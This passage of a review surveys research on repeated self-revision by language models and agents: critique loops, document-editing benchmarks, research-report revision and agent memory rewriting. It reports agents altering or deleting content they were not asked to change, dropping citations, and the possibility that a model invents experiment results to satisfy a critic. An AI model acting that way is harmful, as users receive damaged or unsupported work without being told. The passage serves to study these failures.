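The models generally could not identify what needed revising, although they could revise well. Gemini reached 75.8 per cent when it received the full checklist without being told which requirements it had missed. Models that received half of the requirements they had missed fixed those and mostly left the rest. There were exceptions, especially in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points without feedback.

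Models that do almost everything a critic asks are useful when the request is sound. The RefineBench checklists came from reference answers or from examiners, so the requested content existed, and some of the requirements probably gave part of it away. If a critic asks for an experiment that was never run, a model may comply just as readily by making up results. RefineBench did not test this, since the model could meet all of its requests honestly.

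*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people. Both answered questions, saw an earlier answer and decided whether to change it. On multiple-choice maths reasoning, people improved from 83 to 88 per cent, while the five main models hardly changed. GPT-5.2 fell from 84.2 to 83.1 per cent and GPT-5-mini from 96.8 to 96.4. When the task was to rate film reviews from 1 to 10, people's ratings moved closer to the reviewer's own, but those of all five models moved further away.

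The prompt asked whether the model agreed with the earlier answer, which may have encouraged changes. On the film reviews, a prompt that asked for a change only if the model found a specific error reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. The models could detect some of their errors in maths, where they revised wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. But many attempted corrections failed, and the models started with far more right answers than wrong ones, so revision had more chances to introduce errors than to fix them.

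Tao and colleagues explain the lack of progress in terms of information. Let Y be the right answer, x the question and d the model's draft. H stands for uncertainty, measured in bits. The model produced d from x, its training and chance, so for a reader who already has x and the same training, the draft adds nothing about Y:

H(Y | x, d) = H(Y | x)

The same reasoning applies to factual texts, which a loop without outside information can extend only from the model's training or by guessing.

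The equation assumes an ideal reader who has already drawn every conclusion the question allows. Real models have not, so further work can sometimes improve their answers without new information. That may be why *From Stages to States* (2026) reports gains from self-refinement without a separate critic on three sets of reasoning problems. The largest gains were 2 to 5 per cent on two of the sets, but at most about half a per cent on the third.

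*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured how often three older models noticed their errors on school maths problems and, separately, how often they fixed them. GPT-3.5 recognised 82 per cent of its wrong solutions as wrong but fixed only 27 per cent when asked to check them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10 per cent of its wrong solutions and fixed 29 per cent, presumably because a model can fix an error it never noticed by solving the problem again.

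Over three rounds, GPT-3.5 fixed 68 per cent of its errors, Claude 61 per cent, and DeepSeek, the most accurate of the three, only 17 per cent. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer arithmetic slips, so more of their remaining errors are misreadings of the problem, which are harder to fix. But DeepSeek made only 30 errors and fixed five, so the difference could be due to chance. These figures cover only answers that were wrong at the start, so they don't count any right answers that the same procedure would have made wrong.

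The effect of revision also depends on the form of the answer. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six models the same questions in open-ended and multiple-choice form and let them revise for up to five rounds. Open-ended answers improved in the first round or two, as the models fixed obvious errors and filled gaps. Accuracy then levelled off or fell, and more right answers turned wrong. Multiple-choice answers changed less in either direction. Most drafts are open-ended, so they have both the larger early gains and the larger later risk.

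The newest models in these tests are well behind those of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra withdrew many claims under review, which suggests that newer models may respond to criticism differently, but not that they have stopped responding to unjustified criticism.

### Asking for more in every round

Some loops have no critique step and just ask for a better or fuller version each time. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, ran such loops for 12 turns with four models, on 50 tasks each in scientific ideas, code and difficult maths. Some requests were vague, such as "improve it", and others named a goal, such as more novelty, faster code or more detail in each step. From the second turn on, the prompt contained only the model's last output and the revision request, not the original task.

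For code, the first attempt was usually the best. One set of Claude Sonnet 4's programs passed the tests 90 per cent of the time at first, but pass rates for the stronger models often fell close to zero by the fourth turn. When requests were vague, Claude's code grew to more than 40 times its original length. The missing task description probably contributed, because the model no longer had the requirements it was supposed to meet. When models revised ideas, requests for novelty made early versions more original but later ones less feasible. Llama 3.1 8B's last version was over 16 times as long as its first, but it mostly repeated phrases from earlier turns.

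In maths, by contrast, accuracy reached 76 per cent for Claude and 82 per cent for Llama after 12 turns of requests to elaborate on each step. Across all the requests, Llama had started at 6.9 per cent. Llama is surprisingly small to have beaten Claude on olympiad-style problems, and another model judged the answers, so leniency towards long explanations may account for some of the gain. Still, elaboration is a reasonable strategy in maths, because the steps follow from the problem and writing them out can expose a mistake.

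A model asked to improve a text can also change it without a good reason. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o rewrote its own instructions about 100 times. Their length settled at 200 to 300 words, but each version introduced new terms and special cases without any evidence that the previous one was faulty. GPT-4o called one revision a "significant improvement" in empathy, cultural insight and ethical innovation, though the revision had mainly replaced adjectives and section labels.

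The summarising method Chain of Density also adds material in every round. A model repeatedly finds names and other specifics that its summary of an article lacks, and fits them in without making the summary longer. The article stays in the prompt, so the model can take each addition from it. A model elaborating on a draft alone has no such source. The crucial comparison would be to request more detail about a factual text, with and without the source, and count the unsupported claims after every round. The studies of elaboration above did not do this, so they show that repeated requests make the text longer and cause needless changes, but not how much of the new material is false.

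### Where criticism still helps

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that a second pass is useful to the extent that it has information the first pass lacked. The clearest way to get new information is to run a program. A failed test gives the model a fact about the draft, so it can revise without guessing what a critic wants. Tests also limit the damage from bad revisions, because the loop can keep the last version that passed. In the code experiment by Javaji and colleagues, keeping that version would have preserved the programs that worked on the first turn.

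Even a single bit of outside information helps. When Tao and colleagues told five models whether each maths answer was right or wrong, without giving the correct option, all five scored 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than with self-reflection alone. Much of the gain came from the models keeping their right answers, which they now did at least 97 per cent of the time.

Ruling out a wrong answer does not give a model the right one, however. On a four-option question, a model that ruled out its wrong first choice and guessed among the other three would be right 33 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 was right 41 per cent of the time, GPT-4o about 33 per cent, and Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B only 17 per cent. Open-ended writing has no list of options, so a model told that a citation is wrong could replace it with another invented one.

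More specific feedback from outside the model can produce larger gains. *KG-Guard* (2026) checks answers drawn from a database of linked facts and flags items that look wrong. Revision based on this feedback raised the share of completely correct answers by 17.4 percentage points on average, mostly in the first round.

An outside checker can also make mistakes, which the loop then writes into the text. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested a system that checks medical answers against official guidelines and revises any claim the checker rejects. The system cut hallucinated claims from 284 to roughly a tenth of that. But of the 76 rejected claims left in the final answers, 27 had been correct before the checker wrongly rejected them and the model rewrote them.

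## Repeated editing of documents and research reports by AI agents

In most of the loops described so far, a model rewrote a short text or answered a single question. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and often use tools such as web search, also revise working files and long reports. Users usually ask for a change to one part of a document and expect the rest to stay the same. An agent can therefore make the requested change and still damage the document by altering other parts.

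### Twenty edits in a row

In April 2026, Laban and colleagues published DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that measures this kind of damage. It covers 52 kinds of work, from accounting and Python code to recipes, fiction and music notation, with about six sets of real documents for each. Checking every edit by hand would have required experts in all 52 fields, so the researchers used only edits that a second instruction can reverse. After both edits, the correct result is the original document.

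One of the documents is the accounting ledger of a non-profit organisation called Hack Club. One round trip works as follows:

1. The model receives the ledger and splits it into a separate file for each category of expense.
2. In a new session, the model receives those files and merges them into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the merged ledger with the original.

As in other loops that pass on only the last draft, a payment lost in the first step stays lost. The merged ledger then goes into another round trip, such as converting the amounts to euros and back. After ten round trips, the model has made 20 edits. The score is

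score after k edits = similarity(original document, document after k/2 round trips)

For each field, the researchers wrote a program that splits a document into its parts and compares them. In a recipe, the ingredients and steps each count for 40 per cent of the score, and the tips for 20 per cent. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't affect it.

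The table shows six of the 19 models. The last column gives the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by ten points or more.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
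| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The three best models lost 25 points on average, which Laban and colleagues describe as corrupting a quarter of the document's content. The average loss across all 19 models was 50 points. A short test would have predicted these results poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20.

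The scores may be slightly too high. Another model checked a sample of the edits and judged that about 17 per cent carried out only part of the instruction, and a partial edit is probably easier to reverse than a complete one.

### Where the damage comes from

In individual runs, documents often came back almost intact from many round trips, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. Averaged across runs, these sudden losses look like gradual decline. They caused 81 to 86 per cent of the damage for the three best models, and up to 97 per cent for the weakest. Better models had fewer large failures, and had them later. A user who finds the first few edits correct therefore has little assurance about the next one.

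*TeXFix-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern in single repairs. Models had to fix the source code of documents that would not compile into a finished page. The typical successful repair left the text intact, but 14 to 19 per cent of successful repairs, depending on the model, lost or altered a substantial amount of text. The model with the third-highest rate of successful compilation was the worst at preserving content, so checking that the file compiles would not catch this damage.

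The kind of damage in DELEGATE-52 depended on the model. Deletion accounted for 70 to 73 per cent of the loss with GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22 to 27 per cent with the two Claude 4.6 models. The rest came from content that was present but wrong. Such errors, like a wrong amount in a ledger, are harder to notice than a missing section because they do not make the file shorter.

On Python files, 17 of the 19 models scored at least 98 after 20 edits, the level that Laban and colleagues consider ready for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better on repetitive, structured files than on ordinary prose, though the differences were modest. They may do well on Python partly because developers can train them on code by running it and checking the result, which is much harder to do with a recipe or a short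 story.

Scores also fell further when the edits varied. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 scored 87 when it repeated the same round trip ten times, but 67 when it alternated between different ones. The first result resembles the paraphrasing chains that settled into a cycle. Experiments that repeat one instruction, such as the ten rounds of polishing with GPT-5.5, may therefore understate the damage from a realistic mixture of requests.

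Scores fell more for longer documents. In a test with five kinds of file, GPT-5.4 scored 91 after 20 edits to files of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and 60 with files of about 10,000. Irrelevant documents in the prompt also lowered scores. GPT-5.4 scored 71.5 in the main experiment and would have scored 78 without them. Both effects were small after two edits and grew with further edits.

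The damage continued after the twentieth edit. When Laban and colleagues extended the series to 100 edits, GPT-5.4's score fell to 59, although most of the loss came in the first 50 edits.

### Tools, smaller edits and newer models

Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models a simple set of tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and all four scored lower than they had in the main experiment, by 6 points on average. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The tools should have helped, because an agent can use them to replace one line or run a program and leave the rest of the file alone. In the main experiment, the models had to write out the edited files in full, so they could change any line.

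The tools added a lot of text to the prompt, and the models often didn't use them to make small changes. GPT-4.1 relied on code alone for only 10 per cent of its edits and GPT-5.4 for 45 per cent; for most of the rest, they wrote the files out themselves. The benchmark also leaves out tasks that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet, so tools have less chance to help than they would in some office work.

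A better design can restrict what the model is able to change. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) compared ways of editing configuration files, which control how software runs. In one arrangement, the model wrote a patch (a list of lines to add and remove) and a standard tool applied it. In 14 per cent of the patches it applied, the tool made the change in the wrong place or damaged a neighbouring line, without reporting an error. In another arrangement, the model proposed a new value for a particular field and ordinary code made the change. This produced no misplaced edits, although the model could still propose the wrong value.

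Small edits also suit prose. In *PatchWrite* (2026), readers compared 16 pairs of drafts, with each pair showing two ways to repair a local fault. They always preferred the smaller edit when the facts had to stay the same. All the edits were already known to be correct, so the test supports small edits but does not show that a model would choose the right ones.

The DELEGATE-52 scores cover models up to GPT-5.4. The score after 20 edits rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, and the two models are 16 months apart. More recent models would probably score higher.

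*LEGO-Anything* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. It tracked GPT-6 Astra and three GPT-5.6 models as they built 3D scenes over many steps. GPT-6 Astra was the least likely to make a scene worse, and its final versions came closest to matching its best ones. But all four models sometimes spoiled a better earlier version, which matters for deciding when to stop. Building a scene differs a lot from preserving a ledger, so this result can't replace a new test on documents.

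### Research reports that improve in one place and get worse elsewhere

A research report, unlike a ledger, has no correct final state because it can always include more. Chen and colleagues therefore assessed reports against lists of what a good report on each question should contain. Their benchmark, MR DRE (January 2026), has 266 research questions, with an average of 13 to 26 criteria per question depending on the collection. A model judged whether each report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all.

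Five research agents wrote a report and then revised it. Some revisions followed a request for one missing item, and others a request about format, such as adding a glossary. In a third condition, the agent received only an instruction to reflect on its report and revise it. Chen and colleagues then calculated the break rate:

break rate = (criteria whose score fell) / (criteria at least partly met before the revision)

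| Agent | Reflect and revise | Add missing content | Change the format | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 15% | 30% | 15% | 20% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 21% | 34% | 28% | 28% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 9% | 39% | 24% | 24% |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 10% | 32% | 23% | 22% |
| DR Tulu | 11% | 24% | 14% | 16% |

The agents made over 90 per cent of the requested changes, except for Sonar, which made 86 per cent of the format changes. But they also damaged 16 to 28 per cent of the earlier content on average. When asked to add one missing item, they damaged an average of 31 per cent, so a report that met 20 criteria would lose or weaken about six of them to gain one. Overall coverage fell by up to 11.5 points for every agent except DR Tulu, even though the feedback specified exactly what to add.

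In one case, a user asked for more varied sentence lengths in an article about the software company Palantir. The agent produced livelier prose but left out a paragraph. This was an error, because an agent should not change the content when asked only to change the format.

The break rate depends on a model's judgement, so Chen and colleagues checked 60 of its decisions on criteria it had marked as broken. They agreed with about 96 per cent of the decisions, both before and after revision, so the model does not seem to have counted ordinary rewording as lost content.

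Later rounds did not reliably repair the damage. In a smaller test with 75 questions, the agents received a new request for missing content in each of three revisions. Sonar met about 90 per cent of the requests in the first revision, but its last version met only 66 per cent of all the requests made, even though the earlier ones were still in its prompt. Three of the other agents did less damage in later revisions, with their average rate falling from 33 to 21 per cent.

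Agents had lower break rates when they received several requests at once rather than one, and they still handled most of the requests. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer list of changes leads to less disruptive edits. This gives users a reason to collect their comments and send them together.

### When the citations disappear

Citation faithfulness, which covers only cited claims, and groundedness, which covers all claims, also fell in most revisions. Sonar had the largest drops. After it was told to reflect and revise, its citation faithfulness fell by 56 to 67 points and its groundedness by 48 to 59, depending on the collection of questions.

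Sonar left out every citation in 68 per cent of these revisions. A report without citations has no cited claims for the pages to support, though the claims themselves may have been the same as before, so this result does not necessarily mean that Sonar fabricated more. The average number of claims of each kind shows more clearly what changed.

| Agent | All claims, before and after reflection | Claims with a citation | Claims that the cited pages support |
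|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 64 → 62 | 29 → 24 | 21 → 16 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 153 → 123 | 126 → 25 | 96 → 9 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 62 → 73 | 36 → 41 | 27 → 29 |
| DR Tulu | 85 → 83 | 63 → 63 | 43 → 41 |

Sonar's reports made fewer claims after revision. They also lost many of their citations, and the cited pages supported a smaller share of the claims that still had them, about 38 per cent compared with about 77 per cent before revision. Some of the unsupported claims could be inventions, but a correct claim attached to the wrong page would also count as unsupported.

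The absolute figures are less reliable because the judge saw only a summary of each cited page, written by a small model to save money. If the summary left out the relevant sentence, the judge would have marked a sound claim as unsupported. This problem also affects first drafts, so it is unlikely to explain a fall as large as Sonar's.

OpenAI's agent had a milder version of the same problem. Its reports contained about as many claims after reflection as before, but fewer claims had a citation or were supported by the cited page. A reader of the final report could not trace some statements that were traceable in the first draft.

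### Edit plans and a separate reviser

Chen and colleagues tried two ways to limit the damage. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the user's comment into a step-by-step edit plan, and the agent received the plan with an instruction to change nothing else. In the second, a smaller model with web search took over the revision from the research agent. The table shows the results when the user asked for missing content.

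| Agent and method | Break rate | Change in coverage | Change in citation faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research, no fix | 29.6% | −3.7 | −22.2 |
| With an edit plan | 16.1% | +2.2 | −26.3 |
| With a separate reviser | 10.7% | +5.1 | −30.4 |
| DR Tulu, no fix | 25.6% | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| With an edit plan | 14.1% | +3.4 | +1.3 |
| With a separate reviser | 9.5% | +5.8 | −8.4 |

Both methods protected the content. The separate reviser cut the break rate by more than 60 per cent with both agents, and coverage rose by more than five points. Neither method made much difference to break rates for requests about format, which stayed between 12 and 17 per cent.

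With OpenAI's agent, the reports that kept the most content had the largest fall in citation faithfulness. Anyone comparing the two fixes by coverage alone would have chosen the separate reviser and probably missed that the citations had become less reliable. DR Tulu with an edit plan was the only combination in the table that improved both coverage and citation faithfulness.

A stronger model may not be enough either. Chen and colleagues ran OpenAI's more capable o3 research agent on ten questions, and it still had a break rate of 19 per cent after requests for content. That sample is too small for a precise estimate, and the agent dates from 2025.

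### Telling the agent what to research

In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether comments on the research would help more than comments on the text. They ran LangChain's agent with three models on 50 research tasks. In every round, the agent received the question, the previous report and the feedback, then did new research and wrote the whole report again.

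In one condition, the agent received only a general request to reflect. In the other, a model checked which criteria the report had met and worked out what was wrong with the research. It might tell the agent to look for primary legal texts instead of summaries, without supplying the missing facts. The table shows how much the report's score, out of 100, changed from one version to the next.

| Model | Unmet criteria gained by reflection | Met criteria lost by reflection | Score change, reflection | Score change, feedback on research gaps | Score change, second round of such feedback |
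|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15% | 13% | +2.4 | +15.4 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16% | 15% | +0.1 | +11.4 | −5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26% | 16% | −0.5 | +8.2 | +4.0 |

Reflection changed the reports without improving them much. DeepSeek's reports gained 199 criteria and lost 198. The gains were 26 per cent of the criteria its first reports had missed, while the losses were 16 per cent of the larger number they had met. The agents ran more searches than in the first round, but they didn't know where to look.

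One round of feedback on research gaps added 8 to 15 points. This fits the earlier finding that models revise well when something outside the model identifies what is missing. But the feedback drew on the same criteria that Sabharwal and colleagues used to score the next report. Most users could not provide such feedback, so their comments would probably help less.

The second round of feedback was less useful, mainly because the models stopped meeting criteria they had already met. GPT-4.1 lost 24 per cent of these criteria, while DeepSeek lost 9 per cent. DeepSeek also kept 54 per cent of the citations from its previous report, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-4.1. About 27 per cent of the five-word sequences in DeepSeek's previous report reappeared in the next one, compared with under 2 per cent for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was in effect starting again, and had to find every correct fact a second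 time.

GPT-4.1 introduced errors while revising a report on the finances of the exchange company CME Group. The feedback told it to use quarterly filings instead of annual totals. It found some of the missing figures, but it also replaced a correct figure for net income in the first quarter of 2024 with an incorrect one and dropped a 500 million dollar debt from the list. It could not find the operating cash flow for the first quarter of 2025 and said that the figure was unavailable. This is much better for a reader than an invented number, but it lowered the agent's score because several later calculations depended on the figure.

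### From benchmarks to everyday use

All of these results come from benchmarks with fixed instructions or simulated users. None of the studies observed people using a revision loop in their own work, so they can't show how often a damaged report reaches a reader or how often someone catches the error first.

*Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published in May 2026 by the DELEGATE-52 team at Microsoft Research, describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between edits. It puts the loss for strong models at 19 to 34 per cent, though the average loss for Python was under 1 per cent. Microsoft Research argues that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification, specialised tools and human oversight. That is plausible, but the note gives no measurements from such systems.

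Everyday use could also be harder than the benchmarks. Many working documents are longer than the files in DELEGATE-52, which were mostly under 5,000 tokens. Longer files degraded more. The simulated users in MR DRE made clear, specific requests, whereas real users' comments can be vague or contradict one another. People also often delegate a task because they lack the time or knowledge to check the result.

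### What the scores can reveal about invented content

DELEGATE-52 measures how much a document has changed, so an invented entry and a garbled one can lower the score in the same way. Laban and colleagues separate deletion from other damage by counting the elements in each document:

```
coverage         = min(elements after / elements before, 1)
deletion         = 1 − coverage
other corruption = coverage − similarity score
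```

If a model drops five of a ledger's 100 payments and makes up five others, the count is still 100, so coverage is 1 and measured deletion is zero. All of the damage counts as corruption, along with any misspelt names and wrong dates. The finding that frontier models mostly alter content therefore doesn't show how much they invent.

The researchers also labelled individual failures, but they report hallucination only as part of a group that includes calculation errors, duplicated content, changes of order and broken syntax. In a separate check of the edits with the worst scores, a model judged that 6 per cent had produced content unrelated to the task. This is weak evidence that wholesale invention of that kind is uncommon, though the check would not have picked out a single false payment in an otherwise reasonable ledger.

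Asking a model to compare the two documents as a whole would not solve the problem. GPT-5.4's ratings of how well edited documents matched the originals had a correlation of only 0.47 with the detailed scores for documents of similar length. It tended to give high marks to documents that looked right but contained serious errors.

More targeted checks can do better. *DocOps* (2026), another benchmark for document editing, uses programs to test whether the requested content is present and whether specified parts of the file are unchanged. The programs caught 174 of the 180 faults that its developers planted in correct files, which is good evidence that the checks work for the faults they target. They could still miss an invented sentence in a part of the document that no check covers.

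For research reports, the break rate mainly detects content that has disappeared or become weaker. Some criteria in MR DRE penalise particular false or irrelevant statements, but the break rate does not count a new false claim that no criterion covers. In the Palantir example, the user asked only for better rhythm, but the revised article lost a paragraph and says that the company's software linked financial records and travel logs. The corresponding passage in the first draft does not mention this, though the agent may have found it in its research.

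The most suggestive result comes from LangChain's agent. After an instruction to reflect, its reports contained about 11 more claims on average, but only about two more that the cited pages supported. Roughly six of the extra claims had no citation. These figures are net changes, so they don't show which claims were new. The revised reports also covered slightly more of what the criteria required, so at least some of the additions were probably useful.

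Sabharwal and colleagues found a similar trade-off with DeepSeek. After reflection, its reports scored 7 points higher for breadth and depth, but 2 points lower for factual accuracy and 5 points lower for citation quality. Missing facts lower the accuracy score just as false ones do, so the drop doesn't prove that the model made anything up.

Counting fabrications requires checking each new claim in a revised report against everything the agent had read. Chen and colleagues checked only the pages that the report cites, so their method cannot distinguish a fact that the agent found but did not cite from one it invented.

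## Agent notes and memories that are rewritten many times

An agent that works on a project for weeks, or talks to the same user for months, eventually produces more text than a model can read at once. Some models read very reliably below that limit. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) put 7,000 drug measurements into Claude Sonnet 4.5's prompt, filling 97.5 per cent of the available space, and the model answered every test question about them correctly. A prompt with 8,000 measurements did not fit. A common solution is to have a model summarise the older material and continue from the summary.

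The summary soon needs updating too. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, describe the loop like this:

M(t+1) = U( M(t), H(t) )

M(t) is the memory before session t, H(t) is what happened in that session, and U is the step that writes the new memory. This loop receives new evidence in every round, unlike a paraphrasing chain. But the previous memory is often the only record of earlier sessions, and a fact from the third session may be rewritten dozens of times by the fiftieth.

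A memory that is rewritten many times can lose a fact, in which case the agent may say that it doesn't know or look the fact up again. The memory can also contain an error, such as a wrong figure or a detail about somebody else, that leads the agent to state something false. Only the second failure leads directly to unsupported claims, but most studies measure task success, which both failures reduce.

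### Context collapse

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, call a sudden loss of this kind "context collapse". Their agent carried out tasks in simulated everyday apps, such as email, and a model rewrote all of the agent's notes at each step. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent. Accuracy without any notes was 63.7 per cent. Forgetting alone should only have returned the agent to that level, so the remaining 122 tokens may have misled it, but this is a single case and the difference could be due to chance.

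Their remedy is to store the memory as a list of separate items instead of rewriting the notes as a whole. Each item has an identifier, a short piece of advice, and a count of how often it has helped or harmed. After a task, the model proposes a few new items, and ordinary code adds them to the list and removes near-duplicates. A bad update can still add a false item, but it can't erase the others. The full system beat the alternatives by an average of 10.6 per cent on agent tasks, although other parts of the design also contributed.

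Itemised notes can still be unhelpful. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same method on the same set of apps. When the method had correct solutions to learn from, it raised Qwen3.5 27B's success rate from 66 to 76 per cent but lowered GPT-5 mini's from 14 to 10 per cent. Without those solutions, Qwen's success rate was 65 per cent. Keeping the full logs of earlier tasks gave 73 per cent for Qwen and 23 per cent for GPT-5 mini.

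### Lessons that lose their limits

Many agents store general lessons from past tasks and revise them as they go. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested this with 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved without any memory. They gave it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6 per cent of the same puzzles with the lessons in its prompt. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions together, it solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the lessons.

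The drop from 100 per cent somewhat overstates the effect, because the researchers had picked puzzles that the model got right. In a broader test with 33 puzzles and ten runs, accuracy still fell from 58.5 per cent without memory to 55.1 per cent after one round of updates and 38.5 per cent after ten, even though the model had seen the answers.

Newer models also got worse when they had full control of their own memory, including the freedom to correct and delete entries.

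| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four benefited at first, and Claude Sonnet 5 still scored higher at the end than it had without memory. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) reports similar declines in several unrelated memory systems.

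Part of the problem was that the models grouped puzzles that did not share a rule. They also dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, so advice for one kind of puzzle became advice for all of them. This resembles the summaries that turned a result about some patients into a claim about patients in general. The accuracy scores don't show how many lessons became too general this way.

### Passing notes along a chain of agents

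Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated the effects of repeated compression from those of compressing once. The experiment used 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The player has to work out that two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials, and that pressing one button gives the player three moves to complete an operation before everything stops. Each attempt earns up to five points. The starting position changes every time, so only the rules are worth passing on. With a 300-character note by the game's designer, every model averaged at least 4.6 points.

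Liu compared four ways of playing eight attempts in a row.

| Condition | Who plays | What the player receives | What the writer of each note sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | One agent throughout | Everything so far | (no notes) |
| Record relay | A new agent each time | The full record of earlier attempts | (no notes) |
| Compaction relay | A new agent each time | A 300-character note | The last note and the full record |
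| Relay | A new agent each time | A 300-character note | The last note and the latest attempt |

Neighbouring conditions differ in one respect, so the gap between the first and the last splits into three parts:

```
Memory − Relay =  (Memory − Record relay)             change of agent
                + (Record relay − Compaction relay)   one compression
                + (Compaction relay − Relay)          repeated compression
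```

The next table shows how many points each model lost per attempt in the second half of the sequence, on the ten games where it lost the most.

| Model | Total loss | Change of agent | One compression | Repeated compression | Repeated compression as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 82% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.59 | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 70% |
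| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 40% |

The negative figures mean that new agents with the full record did slightly better than the agent that had played throughout. For the two stronger models, most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. The choice of games probably exaggerates the loss, but the pattern held more widely. Across all 56 games, letting the writer see the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points that GPT-6.1 Sol lost. For GPT-6 Astra, it recovered 0.45 of the 0.54 points lost on 29 games.

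Much of this loss occurs because agents fail to discover the rules. One agent might see a lamp blink before the game ends, and the next might see it stay dim. Neither can tell what the lamp means from a single attempt, so neither mentions it, and no later agent can compare the two observations. When writing the next note, GPT-6.1 Sol kept a correct rule 89 per cent of the time but added a missing one only 14 per cent of the time.

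False rules were less common but hard to get rid of. GPT-6.1 Sol's later notes misstated 6 per cent of the rules on Liu's list. When a note contained such an error, the next one repeated it 60 per cent of the time and corrected it 16 per cent of the time. On the ten games with the largest losses, 18 per cent of the notes' content was false, compared with 8 per cent on ten games without any loss. Some of these false rules were guesses about what had ended a game, which later agents received as established facts.

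Asking GPT-6.1 Sol to list what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open did not help. The score was 1.57, compared with 1.65 for the ordinary request. Allowing 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83, probably because the notes then had room for observations that were still unexplained.

### One fact over fifty sessions

Zhu and colleagues generated long histories of conversations with an assistant and asked the same questions at ten points along the way. In session 4 of one history, the user mentions being loyal to the skincare brand VelvetEssence, and never brings it up again. Brands that other people like come up in later sessions. The table shows what happened to this fact in two kinds of memory, a running summary by GPT-6 Luna and a set of numbered notes that GPT-4o mini could add to, edit or delete. At each point, the model that wrote the memory had to name the user's favourite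 cosmetics brand.

| Session | Brand in the summary? | Answer from the summary | Brand in the notes? | Answer from the notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yes | VelvetEssence | Yes | VelvetEssence |
| 12 to 20 | Yes | VelvetEssence | Yes | MoonAura |
| 25 and 30 | Yes | VelvetEssence | No | No information |
| 35 | No | Not specified | No | SparkSilhouette |
| 40 | No | Not specified | No | LushLuxe |
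| 45 | No | PrismAura | No | LushLuxe |
| 50 | No | No information | No | LushLuxe |

The summary recorded the brand accurately until the line about it was cut. As the text grew, that line moved from 40 per cent of the way through to 93 per cent. The drafts then ran over the word limit, and the system cut them from the end. After that, the model usually answered that it didn't know the brand, although it once named the wrong one.

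The notes went wrong much earlier. GPT-4o mini had recorded VelvetEssence as the user's preferred store without mentioning cosmetics, so the only note that mentioned them was about a neighbour who liked MoonAura. The model answered MoonAura even though VelvetEssence was still in its memory. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five, and at the next two checkpoints the model said it had no information. As new notes accumulated, the model named a colleague's brand and then a roommate's.

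GPT-4o mini took every brand it named from the conversations rather than inventing it, but it attributed the brands to the wrong person. The two models differ greatly in ability, so the comparison is weak evidence about which kind of memory is better.

Separate items can lose their context as well. In another of these histories, the user's budgeting app works with ZephyrBank, while an app belonging to someone called Alex works with StarlingBank. Mem0, a widely used memory system, stored the second fact with "it" as the subject and didn't record what "it" referred to. When the user asked about their own app, the agent answered StarlingBank.

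### When agents admit a gap and when they fill it

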